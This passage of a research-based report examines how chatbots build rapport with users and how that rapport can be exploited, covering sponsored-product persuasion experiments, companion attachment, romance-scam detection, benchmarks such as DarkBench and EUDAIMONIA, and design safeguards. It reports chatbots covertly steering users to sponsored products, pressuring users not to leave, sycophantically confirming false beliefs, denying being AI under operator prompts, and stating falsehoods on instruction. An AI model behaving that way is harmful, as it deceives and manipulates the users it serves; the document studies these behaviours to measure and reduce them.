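| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

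(The last column is the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself make a significant difference to sales of sponsored books. Sales rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Fewer than one in four people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but it still sold many more sponsored books than the search page did.

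This steering did participants little obvious harm, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. About 5 per cent of them changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored. Steering can do more harm when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 23 models and found that most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the operator gently nudged them to. It also reports that a short request from the user could nearly eliminate such recommendations.

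Users may not object to advertisements they fail to notice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people often missed personalised advertisements in chatbot replies and sometimes preferred replies that didn't disclose them.

The evidence on whether disclosure helps is mixed. In Salvi's experiment, the warning and labels lowered sales of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points. This was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so they may have had no effect or a useful one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. This was more useful than telling them it was an AI, since 98 per cent of participants who saw no AI label still knew that.

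Salvi's participants had no history with the chatbot, so a persuasive chatbot can evidently sell to people who have no attachment to it. The experiment did not test whether people would find it harder to refuse a companion they had confided in for months. They might trust its recommendation more, or they might resent a sales pitch from something they regard as a friend.

### Attachment, addiction or ordinary fondness

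Some psychologists think that researchers overstate these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The review concluded that the studies did not establish attachment or addiction. In psychology, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Fondness or frequent use alone does not qualify. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite serious harm.

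The reviewers criticise the evidence but don't prove that such bonds never occur. They had lost their original search records and had to reconstruct their list of studies, which they say is not exhaustive. By their definition, even Kirk's trial measured only part of attachment. Participants rated their sadness at parting and their desire to discuss problems with the model, but a difference of a few points on those ratings falls well short of a bond like the one between a child and a parent.

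Other researchers do use the word "addiction". Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe people hooked on escapist role-play, artificial companionship or asking endless questions. According to PsyPost's account of the research, many could not stop by willpower alone, and deleting the app had mixed results. People who used chatbots for role-play did better when they replaced it with a similar hobby, such as writing fan fiction.

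Doctors have no official diagnosis for chatbot addiction, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires for measuring it may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. Someone who would struggle to write work emails without ChatGPT could score highly without being fond of it.

Both positions can be right if most users are merely fond of their companions and a minority have lost control. People also don't need to have a disorder to find it hard to leave, since the participants who stayed to hear "one more thing" had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most.

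Many users say that a companion helps them. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Some described companionship and relief like that of therapy. People who found Replika useless had probably stopped using it, so the survey would have missed them. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, partly because people felt heard. That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Kirk's trial, which studied the general adult population and could have missed a benefit confined to lonely people.

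Users can lose the benefits of a companion because the company can change or discontinue it at any time. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal symptoms. But attachment did not always keep people on the app. In a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users, described in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, updates and technical faults could damage trust so badly that people gave up the relationship.

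## Detecting rapport that is used to manipulate

Most manipulative uses of rapport cannot be recognised from a single message. The evidence is in the order of the messages and who gains from them. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you" is easy to recognise as putting pressure on the user, but a message asking whether someone slept well could come from a friend, a companion app designed to bring them back tomorrow, or a fraudster who will ask for money in three weeks. Gressel and colleagues point out that most of a romance-baiting scam is friendly conversation with no obvious ill intent, which is why content filters missed it.

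A transcript shows the order in which things were said, but often not who stood to gain. In the savings example, it would not show whether a bank had paid for the recommendation. Researchers have therefore also tested models and measured what users do.

### Testing the model

The simplest tests send a model one message and judge the reply. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers wrote messages meant to provoke six such patterns, then had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. Fourteen models, all now old, showed the targeted pattern in 48 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 77 per cent for "user retention", which meant trying to foster a sense of friendship.

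The retention figure is hard to interpret. In one of the messages, the user describes a terrible day, says there is nobody to talk to and asks for a friend. A kind reply could count as a dark pattern even though it gives the user what she asked for. The score measures how readily a model acts as a friend, not whether it uses that friendship to manipulate the user.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) chose 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI, listed what the users described, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three models write 368 messages on these themes. They scored replies both for encouraging companionship, for example by claiming feelings, and for setting boundaries, for example by suggesting human company, so one reply could do both. All four models they tested in 2025 encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries.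 Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but it and Google's Gemma 3 set the fewest boundaries when users described loneliness or distress, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

Because rapport takes more than one message to build, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested five-turn conversations in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They wrote 120 questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, including friendship and planning a trip. A model playing the user asked each question and kept the conversation going. Other models then searched the tested model's replies for humanlike behaviour, such as claims to have a body, feelings or a past.

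For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a one-message test can miss many of them. The result doesn't show that models become more humanlike as they talk, because even if a rare behaviour were equally likely in every turn, about four-fifths of its first appearances would come after the opening turn.

These tests all use models as judges, so the researchers needed to know whether people would agree with the judges. Three people labelled 1,680 of the DarkBench replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with these people was between 0.62 and 0.72 for user retention, but one judge's was only 0.27 for sycophancy. In the five-turn test, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. INTIMA used only one judge, Qwen-3, and Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that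 the judge's biases could affect the scores.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked their test against users' impressions. They had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of the behaviours. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the version with many behaviours at 4 and the version with few at 3.25. The behaviours made the chatbot seem more human, but the experiment did not test whether they made people check its answers less.

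### Results for current models

In the most recent study, *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for opening messages that had drawn an undesirable social reply, and had models rewrite other openers to make such a reply more likely. This gave 969 messages, each with specific checks, such as whether a model flattered the user unprompted, invented a personal life or failed to say it was an AI when the user seemed to treat it as a person.

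Grok 3 failed 67.3 per cent of the checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8 per cent, the lowest rate of the 26 models. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 per cent, though both do better than Grok 4.7 on general tests of ability. Models still often failed to say that they are AIs, and even Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the checks on this.

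The messages had been public since May 2026 and developers could have trained newer models on them, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, failing 20.1 and 24 per cent of the checks on these conversations. These rates are higher partly because one bad reply in a conversation counts as a failure. They also overstate what ordinary users would see, because the researchers picked messages that older models had handled badly. A failure means that the chatbot behaved in a way that earlier research links to risk, and some failures are minor, such as using "we" to include itself among humans.

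Kwok and colleagues used measures from the five-turn test and INTIMA to compare eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models agreed with users more than the human supporters did, and did more to keep the conversation going. In one simulated conversation, the user mentioned panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and coursework. Several turns later, the user needed to find a document, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised stopping and asking an adult for help if the search set off another attack. When the user had not mentioned panic attacks, the model gave only scheduling advice. A test that sent only the last message would not have produced this reminder, which some users might find thoughtful and others intrusive.

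A better test would distinguish help from a show of warmth. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to do this by scoring, among other things, whether a model challenges users and holds back solutions at the right times. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

A model that scores well in testing may still manipulate users in the products that companies build on it. Operators' system prompts are usually private, so Kran and colleagues could not test their effect systematically. The fake dating apps ran on Claude and instructed it never to admit to being a bot. An inspector would have to test the finished app, with its own instructions and memory, and continue the conversation until the app tried to sell something.

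### Examining conversations

Scam detectors can look at the order of messages, which single-message filters ignore. The tool in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* uses GPT-4o to sort messages into seven stages, including grooming, the first demand for money and targeting past victims again. It also picks out signs such as urgency, requests for money and inconsistent details about identity. The method in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) keeps running statistics, including the share of turns so far that relate to a scam.

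A detector that reads only recent messages may miss the point where the scammer first adopted a false identity. The system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) avoids this by keeping a running summary of the conversation. It missed more scams and took longer to detect others when it ran without the summary. The full system caught every scam in a collection of romance frauds, but the collection contained only scams, so a program that flagged every conversation would have done equally well.

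Predicting when a scammer will ask for money is harder. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn public complaints to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, into 11,573 structured conversations. They then tested whether programs could predict that the scammer's next turn would contain the final demand, such as for money or personal details. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a small model trained on these conversations scored 83.4. Four general-purpose language models without this training scored between 63 and 70, lower than a formula that used only the number of turns so far, which scored 77.6.

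The four models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. The conversations were reconstructed from victims' memories and are much shorter than weeks of real messages. When Sun and colleagues set each program to raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of the earlier turns, its first warning came about one and a half to two turns before the final stage. Those false alarms were premature warnings about real scams, so they don't show how often the programs would flag an honest person as a scammer.

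A program could also check whether intimacy rises quickly and then leads to a request. It could rate how personal each message is, as Kwok and colleagues did on a four-level scale, and count the messages between the first personal disclosure and the first mention of money. This measure fits scammers' methods, since they gather personal facts before they bring up investments. But honest conversations can follow the same course. Students in a study by Kleinert and colleagues felt closer to a stranger after a single exchange of personal answers, and a frightened person may confide at once and then ask for help. The pattern is a good reason to examine the request, but it is weak evidence of fraud by itself.

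### What private conversation records show

Companies hold the best evidence of how people use chatbots, but reading users' messages invades their privacy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make important personal decisions. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, then read machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

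The most common severe risk was false belief, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks were far more common in conversations about personal subjects than technical ones, at about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent for software.

False beliefs often developed when users asked Claude to confirm what they already suspected, it agreed, and they built on the answer. Claude seldom created them by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". This can happen without any intent to manipulate, so a detector that looked only for a hidden aim would miss it. Users who were strongly attached to Claude, or treated it as an authority, were more likely to show signs of having acted on a false belief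 or on advice they regretted. This is a correlation, and someone in a crisis may be prone to both.

The true rates could be higher or lower than reported. The study can detect regret only if a user returns to the same conversation and expresses it, so it must miss some harm. But Opus may also have flagged harmless conversations. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale random ratings could meet that standard more than half the time. If Opus wrongly rated even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, most of the cases of false belief it rated severe would be mistakes.

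*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what users wrote, rather than what chatbots replied, in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. People labelled 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2 per cent of the conversations. This figure doesn't mean that most users relied on the chatbot too much, because the two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion. The researchers found harm linked to the chatbot in 10.5 per cent of the conversations, most often negative emotions or dependency. Five conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages with a labelled behaviour, which suggests looking for users who show such behaviour repeatedly.

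### Measuring the user

Transcripts rarely show whether someone checked an answer before using it, and the user's approval doesn't show it either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. In the hidden-aim experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

Research on decisions made with AI offers a clearer standard. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, reliance becomes overreliance in that field when the system is wrong or harmful and the user accepts its output anyway. Researchers therefore have to record how often people rely on the system when it is right and, separately, how often they do so when it is wrong. (They can also calculate the weight of advice separately for good and bad advice.)

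Suppose a company tests neutral and warm versions of a chatbot, and users' average trust rises from 5 out of 7 with the neutral version to 6 with the warm one. The table shows two invented outcomes for the warm version that both fit this rise.

| Version | Right answers users relied on (%) | Wrong answers users relied on (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Warm, first outcome | 90 | 40 | 50 |
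| Warm, second outcome | 90 | 80 | 10 |

In the first outcome, warmth led people to use more good answers but no more bad ones. In the second, people gave the same trust rating but could hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

Such a test requires some deliberate errors, and these must be harmless, so it is difficult to study the decisions that matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, because testing manipulation in realistic settings raises ethical concerns. A company could get a rougher measure from its records by comparing how often users questioned answers that later proved wrong with how often they questioned correct ones.

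This method works less well for emotional support, where there may be no correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether reliance has become compulsive, has pushed out other people or has reduced the user's independence. These questions are reasonable, but answering them takes more judgement than comparing right and wrong answers.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

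90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8 per cent.

The next table shows how this share changes with the detector and with how common manipulation is.

| Manipulative conversations | Share of them caught | Harmless ones flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1% | 91% |

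Cutting false alarms by 90% would help a great deal, as would using the detector where manipulation is more common, such as among new accounts that contact many strangers. Catching every manipulative conversation would make little difference. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the true rate.

Published results can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that the results don't apply at natural rates. One behaviour, letting the AI decide emotionally important questions, appeared in about 0.7 per cent of users' messages. Suppose a detector catches 93 per cent of these in the test set, and 93 per cent of its alarms there are right. At the natural rate, only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be right. (The true figure might be higher, because half of the harmless test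 messages were deliberately difficult.)

### Warnings and human review

In the main example, a company that closed every flagged account would punish about 11 innocent users for each manipulator. Alarms that are wrong this often justify only a mild response, such as asking a user whether she has met the person who wants her money. The wording should acknowledge that the alarm may be wrong, because people who get many false warnings may learn to dismiss them all. Stronger measures, such as freezing a payment or banning an account, need more evidence.

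Human reviewers could supply some of it, but if each of the 1,089 flagged conversations took five minutes to read, they would spend about an hour for every manipulative one they found. They would also read 999 harmless conversations, many of them intimate. A second automatic check could reduce that number, but only to a limited extent, since it may well wrongly flag the same affectionate conversations as the first. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a payment to a new account or the same life story sent to 50 people.

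Reviewers also need to see the whole sequence of messages, because the flagged message may look innocent without it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend increasing the response in steps as worrying behaviour recurs and accumulates, so a single affectionate message would not trigger one.

### Signs a user can look for

Users have an advantage over a detector because they know things that never appear in the transcript, such as whether they have met the other person and what they have stopped doing. The table lists some signs to look for. "Evidence" means researchers have observed the sign in scams, experiments or records of harmful conversations, and "judgement" means watching for it is a reasonable precaution without such direct support.

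| Sign | Basis |
|---|---|
| A friend or partner you have never met brings up an investment, a fee or a loan | Evidence: scam workers and victims described this sequence to Gressel and colleagues |
| You say goodbye and the reply gives you a reason to stay | Evidence: an experiment found that such replies delay people |
| The chatbot confirms your suspicions about someone who isn't there to answer | Evidence: Sharma and colleagues found that false beliefs most often concerned what other people think or feel |
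| It asks for personal details that it doesn't need in order to help you | Evidence: chatbots built to collect data did this, though people objected less when the chatbot was sympathetic |
| It suggests that it understands you better than the people in your life do | Judgement: Kaffee and colleagues count this as a warning sign, but found it less often than any other |
| You would feel rude or disloyal if you checked what it told you | Judgement |

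No study described here tested whether people who know these signs are harder to manipulate. Several of the signs can also be innocent, since real friends sometimes ask for loans. The absence of these signs proves little in the early weeks of a scam, when every message may be kind.

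## Limiting the effect through design and user habits

Most messages in a slow scam look innocent, so companies can't rely on detection alone. They can also change what a chatbot says about itself, how it disagrees, what it remembers and when it interrupts. Narrow changes, such as removing an instruction to sell, have better evidence than general reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

### Getting a chatbot to say it is an AI

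Labelling AI systems as AI is the simplest measure. Claude and Character.AI display a notice in small type, but a company that builds its own app on a model can leave the notice out, and a phone call can't display one. Developers can also hide a watermark in a model's output, but detecting it takes special software, so it is little help to someone in the middle of a call.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that a model should also say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. They distinguish what the system is from the role it plays, so a chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but must answer no to "Are you a human?" Users can then continue a role-play they enjoy and still find out, if they are unsure, whether they are talking to an AI.

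The researchers tested whether models already behaved this way by asking six of them 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts. They repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 text exchanges per model. GPT-4o judged the replies and accepted only a clear statement, so "That's kinda deep for me" counted as a failure.

| System prompt | How often the models said they were AIs (text) |
|---|---|
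| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, much less often for Hume's EVI |
| Be Jane, a 20-year-old woman | Under 50% for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

A business can get the second result without intending to deceive anyone, just by giving its chatbot a name and an age. Longer descriptions of the character generally lowered the rate further. The researchers also added an instruction at the start of the prompt to always disclose when asked. When the rest of the prompt forbade disclosure, the two models they tested still told the truth less than 25 per cent of the time, and often never.

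Gausen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions aloud, in six synthetic voices. GPT-4o said it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern. A company that has tested only the text version of its product therefore can't assume that the voice version will say it is an AI just as often.

All six models are now old, and each test consisted of one question in English with no conversation before it. Developers could train newer models to be honest about being an AI regardless of the system prompt, or add a filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to one. Neither measure would stop a fraudster who runs his own copy of an open model, because he can retrain it or remove the filter, and neither would protect people who don't think to ask.

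### The dispute over repeated reminders

Learning that a partner is an AI helps someone who thinks she is texting a man in Singapore, but it does much less for companion app users, who already know. In the experiment with German students, participants felt less close to partners labelled as AIs, but they still grew closer to partners they believed were AIs. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites a study in which the benefit of companionship depended on feeling attended to, whether or not the companion was human.

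Some American states nevertheless require chatbots to repeat the reminder regularly. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper arguing that this may not work and could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that people confide in chatbots partly because they know a machine won't judge them or tell their colleagues, and that confiding makes people feel closer to the chatbot. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment that lawmakers want to weaken. The Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026) also reports concern that these confidences lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

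Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't a person will make them feel more alone. They fear that in extreme cases a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The case is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

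Some evidence on confiding points the other way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. The German students also wrote less to partners labelled as AIs. But both experiments tested the effect of beliefs about a new partner, not the effect of reminding people that a companion they have talked to for months is an AI.

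A better test would give reminders to some regular users and not to others, then track their mood and app use for several weeks. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. They accept that a reminder may do less harm in a less emotional conversation. Many users may find reminders merely irritating, since fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for using AI companions in a survey of 404 regular users cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

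### Less humanlike wording

A company can stop its chatbot from sounding as though it has a human life. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* says the company prohibits its models from explicitly claiming sentience or simulating romantic relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that a companion keep a coherent personality without misleading users about its feelings, and that it never show jealousy, neediness or distress when they leave.

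Experiments give some idea of what such rules would change. An invented life story matched to the user strengthened the bond people felt with a chatbot, and the line "I exist solely for you" kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. A chatbot that made neither kind of claim would probably create less closeness and put less pressure on people to stay, but users might not check its answers more. In the Los Angeles study, friendliness affected how human a chatbot seemed much more than how much people trusted it, so users could trust a less humanlike chatbot almost as much.

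Restricting humanlike behaviour mainly disadvantages people who want fiction. The rule that Gausen and colleagues propose would let a chatbot answer "What was your childhood like?" in character, because the user hasn't asked whether it is an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' five-turn test counts an invented childhood as humanlike behaviour. The looser rule suits someone who has chosen to talk to a wizard, but a stricter rule against invented histories makes more sense for a chatbot that gives medical or financial advice, where claiming to have worked as a nurse could lead users to trust it without good reason.

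### Disagreeing kindly

A chatbot can contradict a user without becoming cold. Anthropic describes a conversation in which someone asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched back and forth between answers when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, which the evidence supported, but also pointed out something the user may not have wanted to hear, that they had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

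Developers can train models on such replies, and the *FIGS* experiments suggest that a well-written system prompt can also reduce sycophancy without making a model colder. But developers can easily overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone who shows a chatbot their first short story and gets only a list of faults may stop asking for criticism or stop writing.

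### Warnings, pauses and training

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A writer on Oxford's Uehiro blog doubts that the sentence "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from treating a language model as human. People also get used to notices and stop reading them. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on sales, although another study found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A warning probably works better when it gives users new information, such as who is paying for a recommendation.

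Designers can also add friction, a small obstacle that gives people time to think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who used an AI system to help choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply showed its suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The AI was an impersonal adviser, so the study doesn't show whether friction would work against advice from a trusted companion.

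Since people dislike friction, a company should save it for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. If five of a user's 100 questions concern medicines or large payments, prompting her to check only those five answers spares her 95 interruptions. For a payment, the prompt could ask her to compare the recommendation with an independent source before she sends any money. The system may fail to recognise a high-stakes decision, especially if it comes up in the middle of a chat about her sister.

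AI literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work and where they fail, could help users recognise such moments themselves. But lessons on manipulative chatbots could also make people suspicious of good and bad advice alike. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of two online games that teach players the tricks behind fake news. Players became more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Trials of lessons on chatbots should therefore measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

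### Breaks and memory

OpenAI encourages teenagers who use ChatGPT for long periods to take a break. Android Authority's *Love Gemini?* (2026) reported in January that Google was testing similar messages in Gemini, which may also remind people that they are talking to an AI. These prompts give tired users a convenient moment to stop, unlike chatbot messages that urge them to stay.

Breaks may do little to prevent attachment, however. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial talked to a model for only five to ten minutes each weekday, too briefly to see a prompt that appears after an hour, yet their sadness at the end of conversations grew. Break prompts are therefore better suited to limiting lost sleep or neglected work than to preventing attachment.

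Limiting a chatbot's memory would reduce how much the company holds about a user and how much the chatbot can use to persuade her. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting users decide what the companion remembers, delete it or start again. Deleting everything by default would be cruder, because people would have to explain an illness or a divorce again each time, and some companion users fear losing their conversations more than they fear the company having them. Limiting memory may also have little effect on closeness, because repeated contact mattered more than stored information in the five-day experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues.

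### Keeping advice apart from sales

The bookshop experiment also suggests that changing the chatbot's instructions would work better than labelling advertisements. Sales of sponsored books rose sharply only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so an operator could prevent most of the rise by leaving that instruction out. The operator could go further by keeping information about commissions out of the model's input and showing advertisements in a separate part of the screen.

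This would cost the company money, which may be why it would take a rule to make the company do it. Users would also find it hard to verify, since they can't see the system prompt. An inspector could run the same shopping conversation many times, switching which product is sponsored, and check whether the recommendation changes to match.

### What developers promise and measure

OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance to its safety evaluations in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. Under OpenAI's current policy, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users it believes to be under 18, it must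 also refuse romantic role-play and must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives scores for these two tests. One uses simulated users who push the model towards bad replies over a long conversation, and the other uses difficult examples for under-18s. The table converts the scores into failure rates.

| Model | Failures in simulated long conversations (%) | Failures with under-18s (%) |
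|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5 | 7.3 |

The August models did slightly worse on both tests than the version they replaced, but OpenAI did not find the differences statistically significant. It also saw no increase in undesirable replies on emotional reliance when it tried Sol with real users. The test cases are deliberately hard, so the figures greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see a failure.

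The rates for long conversations are per reply, so they understate how many conversations contain a failure. This matters because a single reply that tells a lonely user to stay could affect them more than all the good replies in the same conversation. If failures were independent, a simulated conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one about 20 per cent of the time at a rate of 1.1 per cent, and about 55 per cent of the time at 3.9 per cent. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

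In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. Astra looked less impressive in two outside tests, *EUDAIMONIA* and *FIGS*. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the outside researchers also counted unprompted flattery and claims to a personal life, which may not break the company's policy. They show that a model can pass its developer's test and still produce many signs of synthetic rapport.

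Anthropic has published more about sycophancy, which its classifier found in 38 per cent of conversations seeking guidance on spirituality, an even higher rate than for relationships. The company concentrated on relationships because they produced more cases in total. The mental health tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cover self-harm and disordered eating but do not test emotional reliance separately. The *System Card* also reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts to state falsehoods that it judged to be low-harm. A chatbot's invented childhood could easily seem harmless, but it may persuade a user to confide.

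Google's public account of its safeguards for minors describes rules but doesn't measure how well they work. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, say the safeguards are designed to stop Gemini from acting as a companion, claiming human attributes or using language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections*, an outside assessment, found that the teenagers' version consistently missed serious mental health symptoms and that users could easily get it to abandon its safeguards. The assessment may have covered an earlier version than the one Google describes, but parents have little other evidence until Google publishes its own results.

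### The case for keeping warmth

Limits on chatbots' friendliness could take something valuable from the people who most need it. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional. Someone in that position might never mention a drinking problem to a chatbot that sounds cold and official. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika and ChatGPT described changes in their lives that they had struggled to make alone. They often said that the confidence they gained carried over to dealing with people.

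Research on human therapy supports the argument too. In 2010 Jessica Sharf and colleagues combined 11 studies of psychotherapy and found that clients with a weaker working relationship with their therapist were more likely to drop out. If chatbots work similarly, a curt one could lose users before it had helped them. But this was a correlation, and clients who aren't benefiting may like their therapist less and leave sooner. A good working relationship also requires agreement on goals, not just a friendly tone. Staying only helps clients if the treatment works, whereas a companion app may profit from keeping users whether or not they get better.

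People who praise these chatbots also report harm. About a third of the users in *Digital Companionship* described negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. One person quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that relying too much on character chatbots "tends to make me avoid real connections", while others said the chatbots relieved their loneliness. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* cites findings that heavier use for companionship is associated with lower well-being. It also points out that disability, stigma or awkward working hours leave some people with few alternatives. Making chatbots less warm would not give these people other company.

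The objection is strong against making chatbots cold, but much weaker against the narrower measures. A chatbot can be patient with someone who is ashamed of her debts without claiming to have been in debt itself, begging her to stay, or hiding that a lender pays for its recommendations. Nothing in the therapy research suggests that people need those things to open up.

### Habits for users

Users can change their own habits without waiting for companies to act. The habits below are based on experiments on chatbots and accounts of scams, not on trials of the habits themselves.

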